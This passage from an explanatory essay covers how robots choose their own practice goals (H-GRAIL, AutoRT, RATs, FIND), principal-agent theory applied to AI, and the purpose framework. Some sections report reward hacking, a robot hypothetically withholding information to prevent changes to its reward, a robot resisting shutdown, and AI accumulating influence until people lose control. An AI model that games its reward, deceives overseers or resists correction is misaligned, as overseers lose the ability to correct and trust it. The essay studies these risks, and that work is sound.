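Even if the robot measured its progress perfectly, its practice would not be useful to people. The staff of aisle 12 sell phone chargers, and the bottle is there only because somebody left it behind. If they ask for A and C equally often and never for B, the bottle, the robot's average success on their requests is (0.95 + 0.10)/2 = 0.525. It could raise its success with the bottle from 0.40 to 0.90 without changing that average. Guided by the progress signal, the robot still spends 80 per cent of the night on the bottle, because progress is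 easiest there.

Baldassarre and colleagues think the simplicity of most laboratories has hidden this problem. When a table holds only a few objects, almost anything a robot learns will match a later request. A home or warehouse offers far more to learn, and some of it is unacceptable. Their examples are searching a personal bag, breaking fragile objects and entering a forbidden room. They propose focusing the robot's exploration on users' purposes.

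### An arm that discovers goals

*A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots* (Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) presents H-GRAIL, a system that starts with an empty list of goals. Its top level chooses between looking for new goals and getting better at known ones. When it chooses to improve, a second level selects a goal using a moving average of progress. A third level learns which subgoals have to come first, and neural networks at the bottom level move the robot's arm.

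H-GRAIL discovers goals by detecting changes in its camera's view. When a button lights up, the system stores the new view as a goal, and later compares the camera's view with the stored one to check whether it has reached that goal. It also records which starting positions have led to discoveries. It can then start exploring from a promising position, for example with a cylinder already in the gripper, and find goals that random movements from a resting position would rarely reach.

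The researchers tested H-GRAIL with a UR5e, an industrial robot arm, which could discover six goals: pressing each of three buttons, grasping a red cylinder, and placing it in a square or a round box. Each of ten runs lasted 1,500 rounds, with up to eight trials per round. Halfway through, the researchers removed one button, which made its goal impossible, and added the round box. H-GRAIL learned the goals faster than two comparison systems and adapted better to the change. It also discovered the two box goals, which depend on grasping the cylinder, much earlier than they did.

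Both comparison systems were reduced versions of H-GRAIL. One had no separate motive to look for goals and found them by accident, while the other explored deliberately but could not choose where to start. The results therefore support including the separate motive and the ability to choose a starting point, but they don't show that H-GRAIL beats rival designs.

Romero and colleagues describe the test as a "real robotic scenario" but do not specify whether the physical arm carried out every run. Even at one minute per round, 15,000 rounds on the arm would take 250 hours.

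The robot discovered the six goals without being given a list, but the researchers determined what it could discover by choosing the objects and deciding that a visible change counted as interesting. It could not have adopted a goal that left the picture unchanged, such as holding the cylinder more gently.

### Language models that propose tasks

H-GRAIL has to discover by experiment that a cylinder can go in a box, but a foundation model's training data already contain a great deal about what people do with cylinders and boxes. A designer can therefore show a scene to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and have a language model write a list of tasks.

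Google DeepMind's AutoRT system used a language model to propose goals for 53 robots in four office buildings. Over seven months, the robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks, with more than 20 robots running at the busiest times. In *AutoRT* (2024), Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues wrote that they believed it was the first system in which robots controlled by a language model drove around real buildings and proposed their own goals. Each mobile robot drove to a spot with objects nearby. A vision-language model described the scene, and a language model proposed things to do there. The language model then checked each proposal and either rejected it or assigned it to a human operator, a learned policy or a hand-written routine for picking things up. The software chose at random among the tasks that passed.

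The language model worked under a written "robot constitution" that ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp or electrical objects, or anything heavier than a book, as well as tasks that needed two arms. Its general rules came from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but Ahn and colleagues moved the robot's duty to protect itself above its duty to obey, because they thought people's requests endangered their robots more than the robots endangered people. In effect, this put the owner's interest in its equipment ahead of the wishes of whoever gave the orders.

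In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, Ahn and colleagues judged 31 to be unsafe or impossible. The model's check rejected 17 of these (55 per cent), along with 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed were all meant for human operators, who refused them. In scenes that the researchers had filled with hazards, 18 per cent of proposals were acceptable when the prompts omitted the constitution and no check followed. Including the constitution in both the proposal and checking steps raised this to 83 per cent (25 of 30).

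AutoRT therefore relied on people and simple safeguards as well. One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. Someone had to keep every robot in sight unless a barrier closed off the workspace. The robots paused when the force on their joints passed a limit, and each had a physical emergency stop. Staff removed dangerous objects beforehand and scattered harmless ones, such as plastic toys and soda cans, so the model had more objects to base tasks on.

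The robots had less freedom than the variety of proposals suggests. The dataset contains over 6,650 different instructions, but the hand-written picking routine made 95 per cent of the attempts and succeeded in 21 per cent of them. The learned policy succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent. AutoRT also left out part of the practice loop, because a robot's successes and failures did not change which tasks it attempted next. Ahn and colleagues later used the recordings to retrain an older policy, whose successes at picking up objects from different heights rose from 0 to 3 out of 24 attempts.

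### From simulated play to practice on hardware

Two systems from 2026 choose tasks based on the robot's record. In the first, RATs, by Zhang and colleagues, a language model proposes tasks based on the scene, the robot's existing skills and its past failures. The software then scores each task by multiplying its novelty by 4*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the average success rate of the skills the task requires. This second factor is highest when *r* is 0.5 and zero when those skills have always succeeded or always failed. It would be 0.19, 0.96 and 0.36 for goals A, B and C in the earlier example, so RATs would choose B if all three were equally novel.

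Other language models wrote a program to carry out the task, ran it, diagnosed failures and saved successful pieces of code for reuse. All this practice took place in simulation. In one of the two simulators, software built a new scene to suit each chosen task, which a physical robot cannot do for itself. The model that set the goals could phrase them freely, but people had fixed the available objects and the basic commands for moving the robot.

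In simulation, fifty rounds of play improved a standard system that writes robot programs. It succeeded in 23.2 per cent of new tasks without play, 24.7 per cent after practising random tasks and 32.3 per cent after practising tasks that RATs chose. The difference between the last two figures supports the selection rule, since the amount of practice was the same. When Zhang and colleagues gave the saved code to a physical robot, it succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts to pick up a cube or place it in a bowl, up from 24. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and the physical robot chose none of its own goals.

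Fang and colleagues' system, FIND, practised on a physical Franka arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug stand. The researchers listed eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer, so finishing one task often sets up another and nobody has to tidy the table after each attempt. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene. The software then samples from these, favouring tasks that have recently failed more often. Each task's weight is 1 − *p*, with a small minimum, where *p* is its success rate over the last 20 attempts.

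If all three warehouse goals were possible, this rule would give C 58 per cent of the practice, B 39 per cent and A 3 per cent. Unlike a progress rule, it would keep sending the robot back to a goal it could never achieve. FIND reduces this risk by including only tasks at which the original policy has some success.

After each attempt, the vision-language model compares pictures from before and after and classifies the attempt as a success or failure. This result serves as the reward and updates the sampling weights. The original policy stays frozen, while a smaller network learns limited corrections to its movements. Over five runs, the average success rate across the eight tasks, as judged by people, rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent. Without the failure-based sampling, the robot improved much more slowly.

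The same model thus helps choose the tasks and judges the results, two jobs that Fama and Jensen found firms tend to give to different people. A lenient judge would reward bad movements and steer practice away from tasks the robot still fails. In this experiment, human assessments provided a check, and the model's figure of 70.4 per cent was close to the human figure. In a separate test, the model judged all 100 pairs of pictures correctly. These results cover eight tasks with clearly visible outcomes, and a cracked mug might be harder to detect than an open drawer.

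People still had to rearrange the scene 30 times during the six-hour run, or about once every 12 minutes, mostly because the arm had dropped an object in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. A robot left alone in a warehouse overnight would probably get stuck long before the staff returned.

None of these systems combines freely proposed goals with learning on a physical robot in an ordinary building. AutoRT's robots worked in real offices on tasks that a model proposed, but they did not learn while working. RATs learned from its own goals, but only in simulation. FIND learned on a real arm, but from a list that people wrote, and Fang and colleagues leave discovering new tasks to future work.

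All of these are research systems, and none of the studies reports a commercial robot that sets its own practice goals. Fang and colleagues write that the large models that now turn images and instructions into robot movements are "typically deployed as frozen policies". This is a general remark, not a survey of products, so there may be exceptions. A robot with frozen weights cannot learn from practice, but it can still choose tasks under a standing instruction.

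## How far principal-agent theory fits a robot

Like any employer, a manager who gives a robot a standing instruction can't list in advance everything she wants. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the value alignment problem as a form of the principal-agent problem. The comparison explains well why a robot with a carefully written objective can still do the wrong thing, but it is less helpful for finding remedies, because many of economists' remedies rely on the agent wanting something for itself.

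### A reward as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's reward function to a contract. The economists' ideal is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal, but people can rarely write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

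Designers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons. They can't think of every circumstance, and each extra term takes engineering time. They can't yet turn some things they care about into a signal a robot can learn from, just as a contract can't usefully depend on something no court could verify. A designer may also leave a gap deliberately and plan to revise the reward after trials, as the parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate when they know more. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

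Suppose a picking robot earns one point per pick, and its reward function ignores damage. Each damaged item actually costs the warehouse as much as 20 picks are worth. Training could lead to either of two policies:

| Policy | Picks | Breakages | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful | 100 | 1 | 100 | 80 |
| B: hurried | 120 | 4 | 120 | 40 |

B earns more reward, so the learning algorithm will favour it, even though it is worth half as much to the warehouse. The designer can correct this by subtracting a penalty *p* for each breakage. A then earns 100 − *p* and B earns 120 − 4*p*, so A earns more whenever *p* is above about 7. The designer doesn't need to know the true cost of 20, only that breakages are fairly expensive.

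But the correction covers only breakages. A third policy, C, might make 110 picks and break nothing, but leave 15 empty totes in the walkway, each of which is as bad for the staff as losing 5 picks. Even with the correct penalty of 20 per breakage, C earns 110 points and A earns 80, although C's true value is only 35.

Economists who study agents with several tasks have found that a principal may do better to weaken the incentive for the task she can measure, so that the agent neglects the other tasks less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this also applies to AI. For example, if the picking reward stopped at 100 picks, B would earn nothing extra by hurrying, although A would still earn only as much as B.

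### What completes a human contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later a vase appears in its path. If the reward counts only boxes, the robot will ignore the vase. A human porter on the same terms would walk around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either.

Courts, social norms and common sense add implied terms to the porter's contract. If she breaks the vase, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, and other employers might hear about it. She might also feel guilty or incompetent, because people learn to judge their own conduct as others would. The robot has none of these constraints unless someone builds them in.

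A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, perhaps nobody cares about the vase. If the vase is sacred, the patients may believe that breaking it will make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want robots that can predict how a community would judge an action in context, and that count predicted condemnation against the action.

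Foundation models have made it easier to predict whether people would object to an action, since their training text is full of people judging each other's conduct. But a planner can predict an objection and still give it too little weight. Its predictions are also unreliable. Even with its constitution, AutoRT's language model missed nearly half of the unsafe or impossible tasks.

### When an incomplete objective becomes harmful

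Incomplete contracts often work well enough, so the gaps in a reward function need not be disastrous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically when such gaps are disastrous. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, such as speed, care and tidiness, and her utility *U* rises with each of them. A constraint limits which states are feasible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*) and keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

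If the robot reaches a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. That may be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's utility will eventually fall below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

- For every level *u*, the set of feasible states with *U* ≥ *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
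- At least one of the missing attributes can fall far enough.

The result doesn't depend on which attributes the designer includes or which algorithm the robot uses.

A small example shows how this happens. Let *s* be a robot's speed and *c* its care, let their true value be *s* + *c*, and let the constraint be *s*² + *c*² ≤ 100. The reward counts only speed. The robot starts with a speed of 2 and care of 9.8, for a value of 11.8. As it speeds up to 6, care falls to 8 and the value rises to 14. At a speed of 8, care is 6 and the value is still 14. At a speed of 10, care is 0 and the value is 10, which is lower than at the start. Care can't fall below zero in this example, which limits the loss. In a warehouse where careless handling of batteries could start a fire, the loss could be much larger.

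Updating the objective helps because it lets the person respond to these changes. She should reward whatever she currently cares about most, relative to how much of the constraint it uses up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this an attribute's sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is the amount of the attribute and *C* is the constraint function. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/(2*s*) for speed and 1/(2*c*) for care. At the start they are 0.25 and 0.05, so rewarding speed makes sense. When speed reaches 8 and care has fallen to 6, the sensitivities are about 0.06 and 0.08, so the manager should reward care instead. If she always rewards the most sensitive attributes and updates the reward often enough, each step leaves her better off. In this example the improvement continues until speed and care are equal, at about 7.1 each, where the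 value peaks at 14.1.

This guarantee holds only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices a missing attribute only to raise a rewarded one. Otherwise it could do enormous damage for a tiny gain, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, and it must not obstruct their updates. Checking every hour may be often enough, but a manager who waits to read a practice log in the morning has let the robot work on the same objective all night.

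The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS records a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. One reason for doubt is that the model's robot optimizes its proxy objective as far as possible, while actual robots stop improving much earlier. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, and find conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe but simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably just fall over.

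Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can make it useful as well as safe. They note that most published examples of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that designers can usually fix a loophole once they find it. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, which is rarely true in a warehouse. An incomplete reward for one of today's picking robots is therefore more likely to cause broken stock or an injury than a catastrophe on the scale they discuss.

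### Where the analogy breaks down

The economic model assumes that the agent arrives with its own interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see an apparently critical difference with robots, since a worker has her own utility function but a designer gives a robot its goal. A conflict can still arise once training has begun, because the robot acts on the reward the designer specified, which may differ from what people want. The picking robot hurries because its training rewarded hurrying, not because it is lazy or greedy.

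In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) examines whether the traditional remedies for agency problems work on AI agents, mainly software that carries out tasks online. He argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, because many failures come from a lack of competence rather than motivation. For example, a robot that crushes a type of box it has never handled needs more training rather than a stronger incentive.

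Pay and penalties are the parts of principal-agent theory that fit a robot worst. Machines do not by default value money, freedom or reputation, so Kolt doubts that fines or prison could deter them. A reward differs from a wage because a worker wants her wage and plans to earn it, whereas a reward only changes the robot's policy during training. After the maker freezes the robot's weights, promising it a higher reward has no effect. Arrow's problem of sharing risk also disappears, because a robot doesn't need protection from a bad harvest.

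Engineers could try to make a robot value its own resources so that it would respond to incentives. Kolt warns that this would create conflicts of interest between the robot and the people it works for, the problem agency law exists to manage. A robot that valued its freedom might also resist being shut down. Penalties make more sense for manufacturers and operators, who already care about money and reputation.

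What the theory says about monitoring applies better to robots. Kolt expects monitoring to be expensive when AI agents work at superhuman speed and scale, or when their work is hard to evaluate. Other AI systems could help, but they are vulnerable to the same failures. But developers can make an agent record its activities automatically, and researchers can run experiments on it that would be impossible with people.

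Speed is less of an obstacle to monitoring robots than to monitoring software. Fang and colleagues' arm made little more than one attempt a minute, few enough for one person to review on video. Engineers can also run the same frozen policy through a simulated situation a thousand times, which no employer can do with a worker. These checks reduce the problem of hidden action more than the problem of hidden information. A video can show that the robot left totes in the walkway, but it may not show why the planner put another job first.

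The largest difference is that people can rewrite a robot's motives. An employer has to work with the motives her staff already have, but a robot's maker can change the reward, retrain the policy or restore an earlier version. Usually only the maker can do this. The warehouse company may have no access to the training software, and the picker at station 6 almost certainly has none. Both have to work with an agent whose tendencies someone else has set, so the economic model fits them better than it fits the maker.

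Even if people can build goals into a robot rather than pay for them, they still have to decide whose goals to build in. Kolt cites Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit's distinction between direct alignment, with an AI system's user or operator, and social alignment, with a wider range of people and goals. A robot that brought one picker her totes immediately by blocking everyone else's way would be directly aligned with her but socially misaligned. Kolt likewise thinks loyalty to a single principal is too narrow an aim.

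### Agency rents and AI risk

Some researchers have debated whether principal-agent theory provides evidence about the larger risks of AI. They focus on agency rents, the extra benefits an agent can obtain because the principal can't monitor it perfectly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue imperfect proxies for what people want, and some of them accumulate influence until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this would require enormous agency rents, and that the literature on human agents gives no reason to expect them.

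Christiano replied that the rents could be of ordinary size. In his scenario the main loss comes later, when AI systems use the influence they have accumulated, and agency models don't cover what agents do with their gains. Even ordinary rents are not certain, because in some models a principal who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer pays none, despite imperfect monitoring. AI systems are also easy to copy, so competition between them might keep rents low.

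The theory is even less informative about accidents. Most models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, but people fear that an AI system will do something harmful that nobody thought of. Suppose a robot could shorten its route by propping open a fire door. A manager who includes this action in her model of the robot can work out that she should forbid it, but she can't discover it from the model if it has never occurred to her. Economists have also rarely studied agents that are more capable than their principals.

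Defenders of the theory answer that human principals overlook things too, so economists would have modelled such oversights more often if they explained many real failures. This is a reason not to dismiss the theory, but it doesn't make the models' assumption a finding. The small rents in existing models are therefore weak evidence that AI is safe and no evidence that it is dangerous.

The robot in aisle 12 used up a set of its owner's gripper pads during a night of practice with envelopes. Jensen and Meckling's term "residual loss" describes this better than "rent", which is the wrong word because the robot gained nothing that it could save or spend. A principal can suffer a residual loss without anyone else gaining.

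### What changes when the robot selects its goals

A robot that selects its own goals is in one way more like the economists' agent, because its learning signal gives it tendencies that don't come from any assigned task. The manager finds her robot already inclined to practise with envelopes, much as an employer finds that a new worker prefers some jobs to others. People created the inclination, but she still has to plan around it.

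The contract also becomes less complete. The picking reward left out some consequences of a known task, but a reward for progress doesn't specify a task at all. This makes updating the objective a less reliable remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires a person to choose the attributes the robot optimizes, and to revise her choice before the robot has changed its surroundings too much. A robot that chooses its own goals could switch goals several times between her revisions. She would then need to approve the goals as well as revise the reward, or limit how much the robot can change between revisions.

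If the robot keeps learning in the warehouse, feedback from its principals can influence it again. A picker who marks a badly placed tote as a failure may change what the robot does next week. Such feedback is closer to training than to payment, because it works whether or not the robot wants her approval.

Engineers have less precise control over a robot's motives when it chooses its own goals. An engineer can edit the reward for an assigned task that the robot mishandles, but if it chooses an unwelcome goal, she may have to edit the rule that generates goals, for example by giving novelty less weight. This might end the practice with envelopes but also prevent the robot from learning something useful. The robot's earlier choices can also affect its next version. If the maker retrains the policy on the robot's own recordings and the robot spent its nights on envelopes, most of the recordings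 will be of envelopes.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a more speculative case, in which a robot predicts that people will change its reward and withholds information to prevent this. Designers might then have to make the change worthwhile according to the robot's old reward, much as employers pay a worker to accept a new contract. The papers on the practice systems in the previous section describe no such planning about future rewards.

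### Is agency the right relation?

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik proposes caregiving as a better model than the principal-agent relation for creating autonomous intelligences. An employer wants a worker to achieve the employer's goals, but a good parent helps a child form and pursue its own, including some the parent would not have chosen. A contract may therefore be the wrong starting point if people want machines with goals of their own.

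Caregiving resembles the way some researchers prepare robots for exploration, as when AutoRT's staff cleared away hazards and put out toys. But parents raise children largely for the children's sake, while a warehouse company buys a robot to move goods. The cleaner in aisle 12 has also not agreed to share the risks of the robot's training. Caregiving may be a useful guide to training a robot, but the company still needs the agency model to decide what the robot may do on its behalf.

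It is wrong to want complete control over another person. The philosopher Sven Nyholm suggests that wanting complete control over a robot made to resemble a person may also be objectionable, at least because of what it symbolizes.

This concern hardly applies to an arm on wheels, and designers could avoid it elsewhere by making robots look less human. People working beside a heavy machine also have a strong claim to be able to stop it, whatever it looks like. But this answer assumes that the robot has no interests that control could harm. If it did, changing its appearance would not remove the objection, and people would have to weigh its interests against their own safety.

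## Keeping self-chosen goals within human purposes

The manager of aisle 12 could let her robot practise only the tasks she has approved. The robot would stop wearing out its gripper on envelopes, but it would never learn anything useful that she hadn't thought of. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) call this the autonomy-alignment problem in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*. People want a robot to pursue certain outcomes and avoid others, and to use its remaining freedom to discover goals and skills that help them. The problem resembles a standard dilemma in reinforcement learning, whether to repeat an action that has worked or try one that might work better, but here the robot chooses between objectives rather than actions.

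Baldassarre and colleagues think the problem is hardest for robots with intrinsic motivation, because intrinsic motivation is a learning signal designed to work without human guidance. They offer definitions for designing such robots and illustrate them with imaginary cases.

### Purposes and desires

The framework has three levels. At the human level, a person has a purpose, such as sorting fruit into containers, and a goal in each place that would satisfy it. In one shop the goal might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate, and in another, apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

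The robot level has the same two parts. A desire is the robot's internal encoding of a purpose. It is a need if the designer builds it in, like keeping the battery charged, and a mission if the robot learns it, for example from a spoken instruction. In each place, the desire gives the robot a goal it can recognize with its own sensors. The third level is the domain, which is the robot's surroundings and body and all the states they can be in.

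A robot is aligned with a person, for one purpose in one domain, if the same states of the world satisfy her purpose and its desire. The robot's encoding doesn't have to resemble her thoughts.

To make this exact, the framework gives the person and the robot each a space of descriptions, *E*ₕ and *E*ᵣ, which leave out the details of any one place. A utility function *U*ₕ scores the person's descriptions, and her purpose *P* is the set of descriptions with a score other than zero. Negative scores count too, so a purpose can include outcomes to avoid. An alignment function *f* translates the robot's descriptions into hers, and it determines both the mission *M* and the mission's utility:

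*f* : *E*ᵣ → *E*ₕ

*M* = {*m* in *E*ᵣ : *f*(*m*) is in *P*}

*U*ᵣ(*m*) = *U*ₕ(*f*(*m*))

The second line means that a situation belongs to the mission if its translation belongs to the person's purpose. The third means that the situation has the same utility for the robot as its translation has for the person. So what the robot's sensors show in a particular shop has the same utility as the description it fits.

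Suppose a shopkeeper wants one to three fruits in a container, and ideally two. She describes the scene only by the number of fruits, so *P* = {1, 2, 3}, with a utility of 1 for two fruits and 0.5 for one or three. The robot describes the scene as a list of labelled objects, and *f* counts the fruits in the container. "Apple and pear in bowl" translates to 2 and inherits a utility of 1. "Apple in bowl" inherits 0.5, and "four apples in bowl" inherits no utility. Because the mission depends only on the number of fruits, it also works in a shop with plums and a crate.

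### Learning the right desire

These equations define a correct mission but don't specify *f*. Baldassarre and colleagues consider three ways to supply it. A designer can build in the desire, which requires her to get the purpose right before the robot leaves the factory. A user can state the purpose in words, which are often ambiguous. Or the robot can infer the purpose from examples of outcomes the user accepts, which takes the user's time and may not generalize.

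Suppose the shopkeeper asks for "a few fruits in a container". She means one to three, but the robot's language model interprets "a few" as up to five. It also labels her small dish as tableware, so the robot doesn't treat the dish as a container. The dish holds two fruits at most. If the type of fruit doesn't matter, there are twelve outcomes to consider:

| Outcome | Number of outcomes | Shopkeeper accepts | Robot counts as success |
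|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 fruits in the bowl | 3 | yes | yes |
| 1–3 fruits in the basket | 3 | yes | yes |
| 4–5 fruits in the bowl | 2 | no | yes |
| 4–5 fruits in the basket | 2 | no | yes |
| 1–2 fruits in the dish | 2 | yes | no |

Eight outcomes satisfy the shopkeeper and ten satisfy the robot, but only six satisfy both. Four of the robot's ten successes are unwanted, and the robot misses two outcomes she would have accepted. More practice would only make the robot more reliable at overfilling the bowl.

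How much this matters depends on what the shopkeeper needs. Baldassarre and colleagues distinguish purposes that a single good outcome satisfies from those that require the robot to master every outcome of a certain kind, because the user will choose among those outcomes later. A robot that always puts two apples in the bowl is good enough if the shopkeeper needs just one filled container, but it should learn all eight of her outcomes if she wants to be able to ask for any of them.

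For this second type of purpose, they propose training the robot to raise its average competence over all the outcomes in its goal. But their formula averages over the robot's version of the goal, which can differ from the shopkeeper's. A robot that had mastered all ten outcomes in its version would score a perfect 1, even though it could produce only six of the eight outcomes she wants, which would score 0.75. Somebody therefore has to check the robot's results against what she wants.

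Examples would help only if they showed where the person's meaning differed from the robot's. If she approved one fruit in the bowl, two in the bowl and three in the basket, all three examples would fit both meanings. She would have to reject a bowl of four fruits to correct the upper limit, and approve a filled dish to correct the label.

### Applying a desire in a new place

A robot has to turn even a correct mission into a concrete goal in each place it works, which Baldassarre and colleagues call grounding. It has to identify the relevant objects, generate arrangements of them that would satisfy the mission, and then learn to produce those arrangements, perhaps with a practice loop like the one described earlier.

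A robot can appear aligned in one place and fail in another. If the first shop had only three fruits and no dish, the robot and the shopkeeper would agree on every possible outcome, so no test there would reveal the misunderstanding. It would show up only when the robot moved to a shop with more fruit.

Purposes that don't depend on a place can also cover things the designer never considered. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that an instruction not to harm living beings could protect species the designer doesn't know about. But the robot would have to recognize an unfamiliar animal as alive. Even if it encoded the instruction perfectly, it could run over a hedgehog that it had misclassified as a brush.

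### Choosing between desires

A robot with several desires also needs a way to choose between them, which Baldassarre and colleagues call arbitration. Romero, Bellas and Duro, in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, also treat the balancing of a robot's drives as part of designing its purpose. One method is a strict hierarchy, in which the robot must satisfy a high-priority desire such as safety before it pursues any other. Another is to give each desire a priority weight *w* and add up the weighted utilities:

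total utility = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + …

Suppose the robot in aisle 12 is carrying urgent totes when it finds a cleaner kneeling in its path. It can wait, or squeeze past within half a metre of her. Passing that close has a safety utility of −1, with a weight of 10. Each tote that arrives on time has a utility of 1, with a weight of 1, and waiting scores 0 because the totes will be late. With eight totes, squeezing past scores 8 − 10 = −2, so the robot waits. With twelve, squeezing past scores 12 − 10 = 2, so the robot does it, even though the cleaner is in the same danger. If safety had strict priority, the robot would wait however many totes it was carrying.

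A strict priority can also make a robot useless. All movement near people carries some risk, so a robot that had to minimize risk before doing anything else would never leave its dock. Strict priority works better for a limit that the robot can meet, such as staying a metre away from people or slowing to walking pace. The robot can then use weights to choose among the actions within that limit.

Baldassarre and colleagues also suggest resolving conflicts between desires by selecting one at random, using a softmax rule that favours higher weighted utilities. This suits practice, where it is useful to try a less promising goal now and then, but not safety. If the weighted utilities were 5 for safety and 2 for delivery, a softmax with a scaling constant of 1 would still choose delivery about one time in 21.

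### Correcting a mission by watching the robot

People will rarely set the right weights on the first attempt. Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a user who improves a household robot's mission after seeing how it behaves. The robot has a built-in need to recharge, with a priority of 2. The user gives it the mission of being near a smiling person during the day, with a priority of 10.

In the first two of eight imagined trials, the robot visits the person by day and neglects its battery. At night the mission has no effect, so the robot recharges, but in the fourth trial it passes a sleeping person on its way to the charger and disturbs them. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and assigns a negative utility to approaching people at night. In the last four trials, the robot visits by day, recharges when it needs to and stays away from people at night.

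The user changed a priority in one case and a utility in the other. A priority determines how much one desire matters compared with another, while a utility determines which outcomes are better within a single desire. Baldassarre and colleagues advise against altering utilities to settle a conflict between desires, because this would also distort the ranking of outcomes within each desire. Lowering the priority was right for the battery problem, but the night visits needed a new negative utility because the original mission had left them out.

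The user also has to know how the utilities are scaled. Suppose a visit has a utility of 1 and recharging has a utility between 0 and 4, depending on how empty the battery is. With the original priorities, a visit scores 10 and recharging at most 8, so the robot never recharges by day. With the new priorities, a visit scores 5, so the robot recharges once the utility of recharging passes 2.5. But if that utility never rose above 2, recharging would score at most 4, and the robot would still never recharge by day.

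Watching the robot worked in this story because its mistakes were easy to see and did little harm. After one disturbed night, the user learned that her mission was incomplete, but if the robot had leaned on a gas tap, she might not have had a chance to correct the mission.

### Focusing practice on a purpose

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) implements part of the framework and tests it in simulation. A user speaks a purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". Software converts the speech to text, an object detector lists what is on the table, and a language model selects the objects relevant to the purpose. The robot then explores without an assigned task, but its gripper starts near a relevant object.

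During exploration, the system learns from the sum of three equally weighted rewards. The first is for novelty, which it measures by how much several models' predictions of the next state differ. The second is for bringing the gripper within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and the third is for lifting that object at least 5 centimetres.

The simulated robot was a Kuka arm on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. Cartoni and colleagues trained it with either blue or green as the purpose, so the red cube was always a distraction. They then tested it on 24 goals, each of which they specified with a picture:

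- 6 postures of the arm
- 2 goals of reaching the blue or green cube
- 8 goals of pushing one of these cubes to within 15 centimetres of a target
- 8 goals of placing one of these cubes in the correct box

They compared their system with two others that explore without a purpose. LEXA, the basis for their own system, seeks only novelty. ALAN seeks actions that change the surroundings and starts the gripper near objects. ALAN's code wasn't available, so they wrote their own version. They trained LEXA nine times and the other systems three times per condition.

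The arm with a purpose did significantly better than the other two on goals involving the relevant cube. It learned to place that cube in a box, which neither of the others began to learn. It did somewhat worse on goals involving the other cube and about the same on postures. Cartoni and colleagues plot the success rates but don't list them. Three runs are also few for a method that depends so much on chance.

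It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the purpose. Two of the three rewards were for approaching and lifting an object, which is most of what the arm must do to put a cube in a box. Cartoni and colleagues point out that the arm also improved at pushing, which they had not rewarded. But their comparison did not include a system that got the same two rewards for all three cubes, which would show whether singling out the cube the user cared about made a difference.

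In the earlier practice example, a robot guided by learning progress spent 80 per cent of the night on a bottle that nobody needed. If its purpose had ruled out the bottle, the robot would have practised with the charger cable instead, because that was the only other goal on which it was making progress. Cartoni and colleagues' system encourages interest in some objects but does not forbid contact with others. A robot that must keep out of personal bags would therefore need a separate constraint.

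### Preserving people's power to act

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham propose giving the robot one built-in objective, which is to increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. They want to avoid having the robot work out what people want, because preferences change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

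They measure a person's power by considering every goal *g* she might have. For each goal, the robot estimates *V*(*g*), the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes, other people's behaviour and its own. It then squares the probabilities and adds them up:

*X* = Σ *V*(*g*)², and power = log₂ *X*

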